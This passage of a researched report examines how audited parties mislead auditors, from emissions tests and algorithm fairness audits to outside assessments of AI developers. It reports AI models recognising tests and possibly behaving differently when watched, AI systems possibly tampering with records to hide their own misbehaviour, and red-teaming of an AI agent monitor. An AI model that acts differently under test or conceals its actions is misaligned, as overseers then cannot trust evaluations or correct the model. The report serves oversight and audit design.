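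Neither method is perfect. A corrupt bank employee with access to the system could still confirm a false balance, and a client can leave out an account it wants to hide. EY's mistake over Wirecard's escrow accounts in Singapore was more basic, since for three years it had no reply from the bank.

### Europe moves its emissions test to the road

Volkswagen's software would have worked no matter who paid the testers, so Europe needed a less predictable test. Since 1 September 2017, new car models have also had to pass a test on public roads, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The Commission had been working on more realistic tests since 2007, years before the scandal, but the scandal may have helped to get strict rules adopted.

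Technicians attach portable instruments to the car's exhaust, as the West Virginia engineers did in 2013, and drive for 90 to 120 minutes through towns and on country roads and motorways. The car's emissions must stay below the laboratory limit multiplied by a permitted margin, called a conformity factor.

The first margin for nitrogen oxides was 2.1, so a diesel with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could emit 168 on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, or ICCT (2016), describes a plan to lower the margin to 1.5 for new models in January 2020. The EU reduced this to 1.43 before it took effect, according to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*, a summary by the makers of exhaust-cleaning equipment. A margin of 1.43 allows 114 milligrams. The EU tightened the margin again in 2022, according to DieselNet's *EU*.

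Some margin is reasonable because portable instruments are less precise than laboratory ones, but the EU put the measurement error at only 0.5, and later at 0.43. The rest of the first margin mainly gave carmakers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged that margin in court and won in 2018. They lost on appeal in 2022 because the judges held that the cities had no right to bring the case.

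In May 2018 the EU added road tests of cars already in use. Since September 2020 a separate law has let the Commission test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to 30,000 euros per car, so it no longer has to rely on the national authority that approved the model. Carmakers still hire the technical services that run the approval tests, the kind of arrangement the Gujarat trial ended.

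### Emissions before and after

Researchers can measure emissions from traffic without warning anyone. A roadside sensor shines a beam of light through the exhaust of each passing car, while a camera reads the number plate. One reading lasts less than a second and reveals little about that car, but averages over many cars are reliable. IEA AMF, an international research programme on motor fuels, found that these averages agreed well with measurements from portable instruments.

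Euro 6, the European standard, set the limit of 80 milligrams. Diesels approved under it averaged 440 milligrams per kilometre in roadside measurements from 2011 to 2017, five and a half times the limit. This figure comes from *Deep Learning-Based Mesoscopic Emission Modeling* (2026), a study of traffic models that uses data from the TRUE Initiative (2018), which measures vehicle emissions for cities.

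Diesels approved under the road test are cleaner. Hooftman (2020) measured traffic in Flanders, including on motorways, and found that they emitted less nitrogen oxide than earlier generations. The JRC also describes the reduction as substantial, but its size is less certain. The two models in the traffic study estimate an average of about 135 milligrams for all Euro 6 diesels, compared with the measured 440. The study attributes the gap to the newest cars, which were missing from the roadside sample. If that is right, the improvement was large, but the 135 figure is weaker evidence than a measurement because it comes from models.

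The new test may not be the only reason for the improvement, since carmakers also faced lawsuits and recalls in those years. It does not affect older diesels still on the road, whose emissions remained a concern in Flanders.

### Drives that don't count as tests

Road tests have limits too. *RTLola on Board* (2021) describes a phone app that guides a driver through the test and checks whether the drive meets the rules. In the second of two trials in an Audi A6 diesel, the drive was invalid because it exceeded the permitted "driving dynamics", which depend largely on how hard the driver accelerates. The rules also exclude temperatures below −7 °C or above 35 °C and relax the emissions limit between −7 and 0 °C. Even so, a car that cleaned its exhaust fully only above 15 °C would now have to pass at 5 °C, which the laboratory test never required.

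If a phone can work out whether a drive still counts as a test, so can an engine's control unit. A carmaker could program the unit to clean the exhaust less after a burst of hard acceleration. This would normally be illegal, but the official test would not reveal it.

The carmaker would gain much less than Volkswagen did, though. The first part of nearly any ordinary drive could belong to a valid road test, so a cheating car would have to keep its emissions low for much of its normal use. Roadside sensors could help catch any remaining cheating, because they measure emissions however people are driving.

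### What Gujarat kept of its reform

The pollution board's leaders approved the new audit rules in 2012, but the High Court did not agree until 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, plants have since paid a fixed fee, and software has assigned the auditors at random so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. By 2019 the board had not introduced the repeat visits, and its officials only read through the reports. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from the organisation that supported the trial, suggests that a lack of staff or money, or pressure from existing auditors, may explain this.

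India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined audit reports on 26 large plants for 2017 to 2019. The reports' air pollution figures did not match those from the board's inspections and from online monitors, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 report on Gujarat's air. The state government had also abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, although the number of plants the board had to supervise was growing.

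This does not prove that the reform failed, because many of the 26 were power stations, refineries and other heavy industry unlike the plants in the trial, and the chapter does not give the size or direction of the differences. But it shows why the repeat visits mattered. Without them, the board can't easily tell which auditors are accurate, and an auditor on a fixed fee profits most by doing the least work.

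Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's system but did not adopt it. In August 2025 India introduced national rules that assign environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. If a government officer's findings differ from the auditor's, the officer's prevail, and the reasons must be put in writing. This could correct a careless audit, but it could also let an official protect a polluter from a strict auditor. Outsiders could tell which had happened if they could read both reports, but Nivit Kumar Yadav of the Centre for Science and Environment, a research group in New Delhi, told the magazine that audit findings have rarely become public in more than three decades.

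## Algorithm audits in which the firm knows the questions, 2019 to 2026

Regulators also have to check computer systems that decide who gets a loan, which posts people see or which advertisements a website accepts. They rarely get to read the code, so an auditor usually sends the system a set of questions, called queries, and studies the answers. For example, an auditor who suspects a bank of favouring men can submit a few hundred loan applications and compare the approval rates for men and women.

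An algorithm auditor often has to announce the audit in advance, and may have to send queries through a special channel the firm built. If the firm can tell an auditor's query from a customer's, it can answer the two differently, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner on the test rollers than on the road. Since 2019 researchers have used "fairwashing" to mean making a biased system look fair.

### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

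Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements, in 2018. In 2024 Japanese regulators worried about fake investment schemes and false celebrity endorsements searched the library to see how well Meta was dealing with them. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. It estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

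Reuters reconstructed what happened next from internal Meta documents, in a report republished by Carrier Management (2025). Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam advertisements. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. According to the documents, they wanted to make such material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 suspect advertisements a week, and then none for four days. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not require verification. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

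Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because Meta had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He said fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by half in the past year.

Stone is right that the deletions protected some users, but they also made the regulators' searches useless as a measure of how common scams were. Suppose the platforms carried 10,000 scam advertisements and the usual searches would have found 500 of them. If Meta deleted only those 500, the searches would find nothing, although 95% of the scams remained. The fall in users' reports is better evidence for Meta, since users report what they come across, but the figure comes from Meta itself.

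On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam advertisements. The Commission suggests verifying advertisers as one remedy (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The finding concerns how Meta assessed and reduced the risk, not the library searches, and Meta can still contest it.

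### A special Llama 4 for a public ranking

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an AI model that anyone could download. A different version, which Meta had not released, had already reached second place on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Users noticed that the released model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked one, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The released model came 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

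Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. It had labelled the entry "experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena then changed its rules and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons.

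Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Because of the label, this was milder than a secret substitution, though people who consult a ranking reasonably expect it to describe the model they can use. People discovered the difference within days because anyone could download the released model and compare it with the ranked one. An auditor limited to a channel the firm provides cannot make that comparison.

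### How few answers a firm has to change

A firm may not need a special version of its system to pass an audit, because changing a handful of answers can be enough. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculated how many answers a firm would have to change in audits that compare two groups, such as men and women applying for loans. The firm passes if the gap between the groups' approval rates stays within a set tolerance.

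Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the bank's real gap is 6, so the bank has to hide an excess of 1 point, or 0.01. The auditor sends 400 applications, half from men and half from women. If the bank turns one woman's refusal into an approval, the women's approval rate rises by 1/200, or half a point. Two such changes are enough to pass. In general:

m = d × s, rounded up to a whole number

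Here m is the smallest number of answers the firm must alter, d is the excess gap it wants to hide, and s is the number of queries about the smaller group. Hiding an excess of 10 points in the same audit would take 20 altered answers. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from women, each altered answer would move their approval rate by 2.5 points, so 4 would be enough. Cheating is therefore easier when auditors send few queries about the smaller group.

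The auditor can fight back by including check questions, whose true answers the auditor already knows. One way to learn these is to put the same questions to the firm's public service as an ordinary customer. If the firm alters the answer to any check question, the auditor catches it. The chance of this is:

1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

In this formula, k is the number of check questions, n is the total number of queries in the audit, and m is again the number of altered answers. q is the chance that a check question looks ordinary to the firm, so that the firm can't know to leave its answer unaltered. The chance that the firm alters the answer to such a question is m ÷ n.

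If q is 0.8, each check question has a 0.4% chance (0.8 × 2 ÷ 400) of exposing the bank that alters 2 answers out of 400. The auditor has a 2% chance of catching the bank with five check questions and only an 18% chance with 50.

The auditor is much more likely to catch a firm that has more to hide. In one simulation, Godinot and colleagues used records of American criminal defendants and a model whose results differed by 16.4 points between two racial groups. To hide half of this gap, the firm had to alter 39 of 1,389 answers. Each check question had a 2.2% chance of exposing the deception, and 50 questions together had a 68% chance.

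### Why one source of answers is not enough

An auditor cannot catch a careful firm without check questions or other outside evidence. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove this in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* for an auditor who sees only the firm's answers.

Suppose a fair bank answers an auditor's queries honestly, and a biased bank sends the same answers the fair bank would. The auditor receives identical data from both, so no statistical test can tell them apart, however many queries the auditor makes. The biased bank would fail only if no set of answers could pass, in which case the fair bank would fail too.

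The proof assumes that the firm knows what the auditor is measuring and makes no mistakes. A careless firm might be caught giving two different answers to the same question. But an auditor can't count on that, and the calculation above suggests that a firm may need to change so few answers that it can easily keep them consistent.

### Comparing the answers with what customers see

The same paper proposes a second source of answers that the firm does not control, such as the pages ordinary users see. During the 2024 European Parliament elections, for example, researchers found significant differences between TikTok's official data channel and its public site.

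Such differences don't always mean that the firm has cheated, because the two sources may record things differently. In the paper's experiment, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2% of the time, so even an honest firm's answers would differ from the second source in 5.8% of comparisons. If a firm altered 10% of its answers, the mismatch rate would rise to about 14.6%, or about 19 mismatches in 127 comparisons instead of 7. In a test on American census records, 127 comparisons gave the auditor a 70% chance of detecting the manipulation.

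This remedy depends on the firm being unable to tell the auditor from its ordinary users, and on the auditor having measured the normal rate of mismatches without the firm's help. If the firm supplied that rate, it could claim 15%, and mismatches caused by its cheating would look normal.

Auditors also need enough access to gather the second set of answers. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were giving researchers inadequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

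### Keeping some of the right answers private

An auditor can sometimes detect manipulation without seeing the firm's other answers by collecting cases whose right answers are known. To make a biased system look fair, a firm usually has to give some wrong answers, so an unusually high error rate is suspicious. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how well this works.

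They first proved that the auditor must keep the test cases private. A firm that knows them can choose a set of answers that looks both fair and accurate. The auditor therefore can't use well-known public datasets, which are the easiest to get.

They then simulated audits with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities. Firms could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points without raising suspicion. When the task was to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, increasing the number of cases towards 5,000 reduced the gap a firm could hide to almost nothing. In the other experiments, a firm could always hide some of the gap. Those tasks were harder, so even honest systems made many mistakes, and a cheating firm's altered answers did not stand out.

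The method also requires the auditor to know how accurate an honest firm's system should be. If the auditor expects too much accuracy, an honest firm with a mediocre system will appear to be cheating.

### Hiding the real questions in a larger set

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues suggest keeping the firm from learning which answers the auditor checks. The auditor and the firm first agree on a large set of queries. The firm answers all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks some of the queries at random and retrieves only those answers, using a form of encryption called private information retrieval that hides the selection from the firm. The auditor learns nothing about the other answers, which protects the firm's business secrets. Retrieving an answer from a one-gigabyte database took about a tenth of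 a second.

The table compares this method with an ordinary audit in three of the paper's simulations. In each, the firm wanted to hide half of its gap, the auditor had 50 check questions, and the large set contained twice as many queries as the auditor used.

| Data | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden questions | Chance of catching the firm, ordinary audit | Chance of catching the firm, hidden questions |
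|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The firm had to alter about four times as many answers, partly because the set was twice as large. Doubling the set doubles the number of altered answers but leaves their share of the total unchanged, so it doesn't make a check question more likely to hit one. The auditor's chances improve because the firm can't tell which answers the auditor will draw, so to be fairly sure of passing it has to remove the whole gap instead of half. A firm content with an even chance of passing could remove only half, and the check questions would then catch it about as often as in an ordinary audit.

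The method helps little when the gap is small and one group is rare. In the hate speech example, the gap was less than one percentage point and the smaller group made up 8% of the queries.

To hide the questions, an auditor also needs a regulator who can make the firm take part and a large set of queries that resembles the firm's real customers. The firm still knows that every query in the set belongs to an audit and could answer them all with a fairer system than the one its customers use, so the auditor needs check questions or a second source.

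### Changing the system after the audit

A firm can also answer every query honestly and switch to a different system after the auditor leaves. If the auditor repeats the same questions, the new system only has to give the same answers as the old one. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) examined whether an auditor could prevent this by choosing the queries cleverly.

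They proved that if a system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, no strategy works better than choosing queries at random, because the auditor can't use one answer to predict how the firm might later answer another query. Their experiments suggest that the large models common in practice come close to this. They conclude that regulators need more than the ability to ask questions. Repeated audits would also help if the auditor sent new queries each time, as Europe's repeated road tests of cars already in use do.

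### When the model itself recognises a test

In all these cases, people at a firm decide to treat the auditor differently. This includes Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software to recognise the test. But a large AI model may recognise a test without anyone programming it to, because test scenarios are often tidier or stranger than real requests and its training texts include descriptions of such tests.

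The International AI Safety Report, an expert review written for governments, concluded in February 2026 that AI models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which made testing before release less reliable. That winter Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of the model's behaviour because its output so often included statements that it was probably being tested.

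Such remarks do not prove that a model would act differently with real users. To find out, testers have to compare its behaviour in similar situations with and without signs of a test. A model may also respond to these signs without mentioning them, so a lack of remarks is only weak reassurance.

The threat of a fine may deter a firm from cheating, but it does not change how an existing model responds to a test, and the test results may mislead the developer as much as the auditor. Hiding the real questions in a larger set does not help if the whole set looks artificial to the model. Comparing the test results with records of how the model behaves with real users is a better check, but usually only the developer has those records.

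## Attesting to AI developers' compliance when they choose the evidence, 2023 to 2026

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how they train their models and how those models behave outside tests. They have shown more of it to outside assessors since 2023, and by late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, had agreed to let assessors work in their offices. Some people now want assessors to provide attestations, which state that a developer has kept a commitment but don't make the evidence public. But developers still choose much of what the assessors see.

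### From testing models to reading records

In early 2023 ARC Evals, a small research group that became the non-profit METR later that year, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. It never received the version that OpenAI released, so its results did not strictly apply to the model people used. OpenAI has continued to let outsiders test early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, OpenAI said that assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final candidates for release.

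A test of a finished model reveals little about its training and might miss an ability that training had taught the model to hide. In 2025 METR therefore asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident in its test results. These answers were management representations, like those in a financial audit. METR's public report left out the checklist's exact wording and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, but readers could not tell exactly what OpenAI had stated.

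METR also began to review Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. The following March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed Anthropic's redactions.

In May, METR (2026) criticised another of these reports, from February, in which Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR adds in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, and that METR had not examined whether Anthropic was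 right to leave it out.

Early in 2026 METR also got access to several companies' most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Each company received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets. Assessors would see that information and publish their conclusions.

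Boero (2026) writes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto its reports. The company can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

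METR had been investigating since August whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on this for eleven weeks, holding about 15 interviews and examining data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

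Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for evidence. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to test the unreleased models. Halfway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

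Anthropic could also redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. It could describe that evidence only in general terms, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. METR wrote that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

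Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious because many readers of the assessment were worried about faster development, but outsiders cannot tell which redactions it justifies.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and this time it could compare the public version with a private one. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That was consistent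 with the public statement, but readers would probably have guessed a lower figure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR would have had much less basis for disagreeing without the private version of the report.

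### OpenAI's narrower pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, OpenAI had already asked for time to fix problems before assessors make them public, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

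Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work in OpenAI's offices, limited to the company's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model deceives people, manipulates them or games its tasks. Transluce will therefore learn how good these tests are, but it has no general mandate to examine how OpenAI uses its models.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will examine training, testing and OpenAI's internal use of models. OpenAI agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without such disclosure, readers may assume that an investigation was complete.

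Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI let them in voluntarily.

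### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed their four levels of assurance in January 2026, before any of these arrangements existed. The costs below are loose estimates.

| Level | What the assessor can use | Main methods | Cost | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Several versions of a model, written statements, a few internal documents | Private tests, some interviews | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed models or training runs, any deliberate concealment |
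| 2. Moderate | Partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of logs, computing records, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, comparing policy with practice | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Full access to all models, detailed logs, any system or decision | Continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties |
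| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident logs everywhere, hardware, several independent teams | Unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware itself | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At the first two levels, the assessor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. At level 1 the assessor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2 the assessor relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the areas they sample are typical of the rest. A level 2 assessor might discover that a company skipped its own safety checks or reported only its most favourable results, but could miss a training run that the company had deliberately kept out of its records.

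Brundage and colleagues write that even level 3 would not satisfy someone who believed the company would take every chance to cheat. They reserve level 4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

They thought level 1 was already possible and expected level 2 to be possible by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 might follow in early and late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. METR's autumn work at Anthropic roughly matched level 2 in its length, interviews and computing records. But it covered only one question, and METR did not test the unreleased models, so it was not a full level 2 audit of the company.

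### How a developer could mislead an assessor

A developer can tamper with records more easily than Wirecard could. Wirecard's managers needed a trustee to sign letters, but a developer may need no accomplice outside the company. Its training logs, which list when a run started, which chips it used and how the model improved, are files on its own computers. Someone with enough access could edit or delete them.

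A developer could easily mislead an assessor by supplying a checkpoint that had received extra safety training and using a different one for its own work. It could also add a filter that blocked dangerous answers during the assessment and loosen it afterwards. The assessor would correctly measure the model it received, as the laboratories did with Volkswagen's cars, but the result would not describe the model in use.

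A developer can also control what an assessor sees by setting the scope of the assessment, as Enron did when it limited its lawyers' review of the Watkins warning. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies keep many models at once, including research versions, special versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even if the developer never lied, an assessor could correctly find that the main product was safe and never learn about a riskier internal model.

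Checking an AI developer's compliance differs from auditing company accounts in several ways. Most business transactions involve another party, such as a customer or a bank, whom an auditor can ask to confirm them. A company that trains a model on its own chips may have no such counterparty. It leaves some traces outside the company, mainly in its purchases of hardware and electricity, but these reveal little about what the chips were doing.

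Accountants broadly agree on what a bank balance is. By contrast, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. An assessor who attests that "the risk is low" is mostly giving an opinion, as Andersen's partners were when they judged Enron's Raptors. Whether a company kept a promise about the number or size of its training runs is closer to a bank balance, because the question has a right answer.

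Unlike an account book, an AI model with access to a company's computers might change the records of what it did, so logs can be wrong without anyone at the company intending it. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. That month it also reported that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents and had found several new weaknesses.

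AI assessors have an advantage over ZZZZ Best's auditor, who saw a building once, with an escort, because they can run an exact copy of a model thousands of times. Brundage and colleagues recommend running these tests in secure computing environments where the developer cannot watch or influence them, so that the developer cannot alter the answers. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

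### One training run missing from the list

Suppose a developer has promised not to train any model using more than an agreed amount of computing power, and an assessor must attest that it kept the promise. The developer completed 40 training runs in the past year. One broke the limit, and the developer left it off the list it gave the assessor.

The assessor picks 8 of the 39 listed runs at random and checks their logs and chip records. All 8 comply. The other 31 would too, so the assessor could check every run on the list without finding the violation.

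Now suppose the assessor has built a complete list of all 40 runs without the developer's help. A random sample of 8 has a one in five chance of including the forbidden run. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the assessor would need to check 32 runs. Sampling works better when violations are common. If 5 of the 40 runs had broken the limit, a sample of 8 would include at least one of them about 69% of the time.

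But an assessor with a complete list of runs could find an omission without sampling, by comparing that list with the developer's, and could then ask why the developer had left the run out. Money is therefore better spent on building an independent list than on checking more runs from the developer's list.

Even a true attestation might reassure people too much. METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. A developer could therefore comply with a limit on the size of its training runs and still improve its models quickly by other means.

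### Checking that the records are complete

An assessor can start with the chips to build an independent list. A developer with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If its records account for 195 million, 21 million remain unexplained. During those hours, the chips may have been idle, broken or running something the developer did not record.

The agreed limit determines whether the gap matters. If a forbidden run would need at least 50 million chip-hours, the gap is too small to hide one, but if it would need only 15 million, the assessor has to investigate further. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of check compute accounting. A developer could get around it by recording a forbidden run under another heading, such as answering customers' questions. The assessor would then have to compare that heading with other evidence, such as the number of customers the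 company charged.

The assessor must also know how many chips the developer has access to. Purchase records and invoices from companies that rent out computing power help. The assessor should get these invoices directly from the supplier, as auditors do with bank confirmations. But a supplier may not be neutral, since several large cloud companies own shares in the developers they serve. A developer could also rent chips from a supplier it never mentioned, much as a dishonest audit client can leave out a bank account.

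Electricity readings give a rough check on a developer's declarations. A data centre that uses far more power than its declared chips could draw probably contains undeclared ones. However, a power meter cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, and the readings do not cover sites the assessor does not know about.

Invoices and meter readings already exist, so assessors could ask for them now. A full account of a large developer's computing is much harder to obtain. Brundage and colleagues say that assessors at the lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust, and they expect detailed accounting only at level 3. They also propose protected channels for whistleblowers, and rewards for disclosing computing power that the company has not accounted for, because employees may know about a hidden run before it shows up in meter readings.

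### Checking that the records are authentic

An assessor who has all the records must still check whether anyone has changed them. On the day a developer makes a record, it can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one letter of the file, and send it to an outside party. A year later, the assessor can calculate the fingerprint again and compare it with the one the outside party received.

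If each record also includes the fingerprint of the one before it, nobody can remove or insert a record without breaking the chain. Enron would have found it harder to backdate the Talon contracts if an outside party had held the fingerprints and known when the final versions appeared.

A seal cannot show that a record was true when it was made. If Wirecard had sealed its trustee's false letters on the day they arrived, the seals would have proved only that nobody had changed the letters since. A seal also does not help if the developer never recorded a training run. To reduce these risks, the computers that do the training would have to create and seal the records automatically, in a way that neither staff nor AI models could interfere with.

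Although the fingerprints are ordinary technology, applying them reliably across a developer's whole network is not. Brundage and colleagues place detailed logs with this kind of protection at level 3 and tamper-evident logging everywhere at level 4, so by their forecast neither would be ready before 2027.

### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An assessor also needs to rule out a substitution like the one Meta made when it entered a special version of Llama 4 in a public ranking. If the assessor can inspect the files on the machines that serve customers, they can check whether the files' fingerprints match those of the audited model. Otherwise, the assessor can put the same questions to the audited model and the public service and compare the answers.

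Comparing the audited model with the public service takes many requests, because models often vary their answers. Suppose the audited model refuses a type of request 30% of the time and the public service refuses it 40% of the time. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance with 50 requests to each, but is very unlikely to with 1,000. Even then, the cause might be a filter or a change in the instructions that accompany each request, rather than a different model. The assessor would have to examine the whole system to find out.

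Brundage and colleagues include statistical comparisons in level 2, which they expected to be ready by mid-2026. This makes identity the easiest of the three checks for a public product. Identity is harder to check for models that only the developer's staff use, because the assessor cannot use them as an ordinary customer. Any result also goes out of date quickly, since a developer can replace the model or loosen a filter the next day. Hardware that proves which model it is running would help, but it belongs to level 4.

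### Whether a lie to an assessor is illegal

The American rule against misleading auditors, which the SEC extended after Enron, covers accountants who examine a company's financial statements but not organisations that assess AI models.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The ban does not mention assessors, but its wording is not limited to public statements, so it may cover lies told to them.

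Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for giving misleading information in reply to a formal request, up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also sets fines of up to 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover for giving misleading information to "notified bodies", the outside assessors that governments have designated to check certain high-risk products. METR's voluntary work for AI developers does not make it a notified body.

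A developer that sells shares to the public may also commit securities fraud if it cites an attestation that it knows to be false. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares when METR's assessment appeared, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Like the rules on misleading auditors, all these laws punish a deception only after somebody discovers it.

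### Limited audits now, or none until they are stronger

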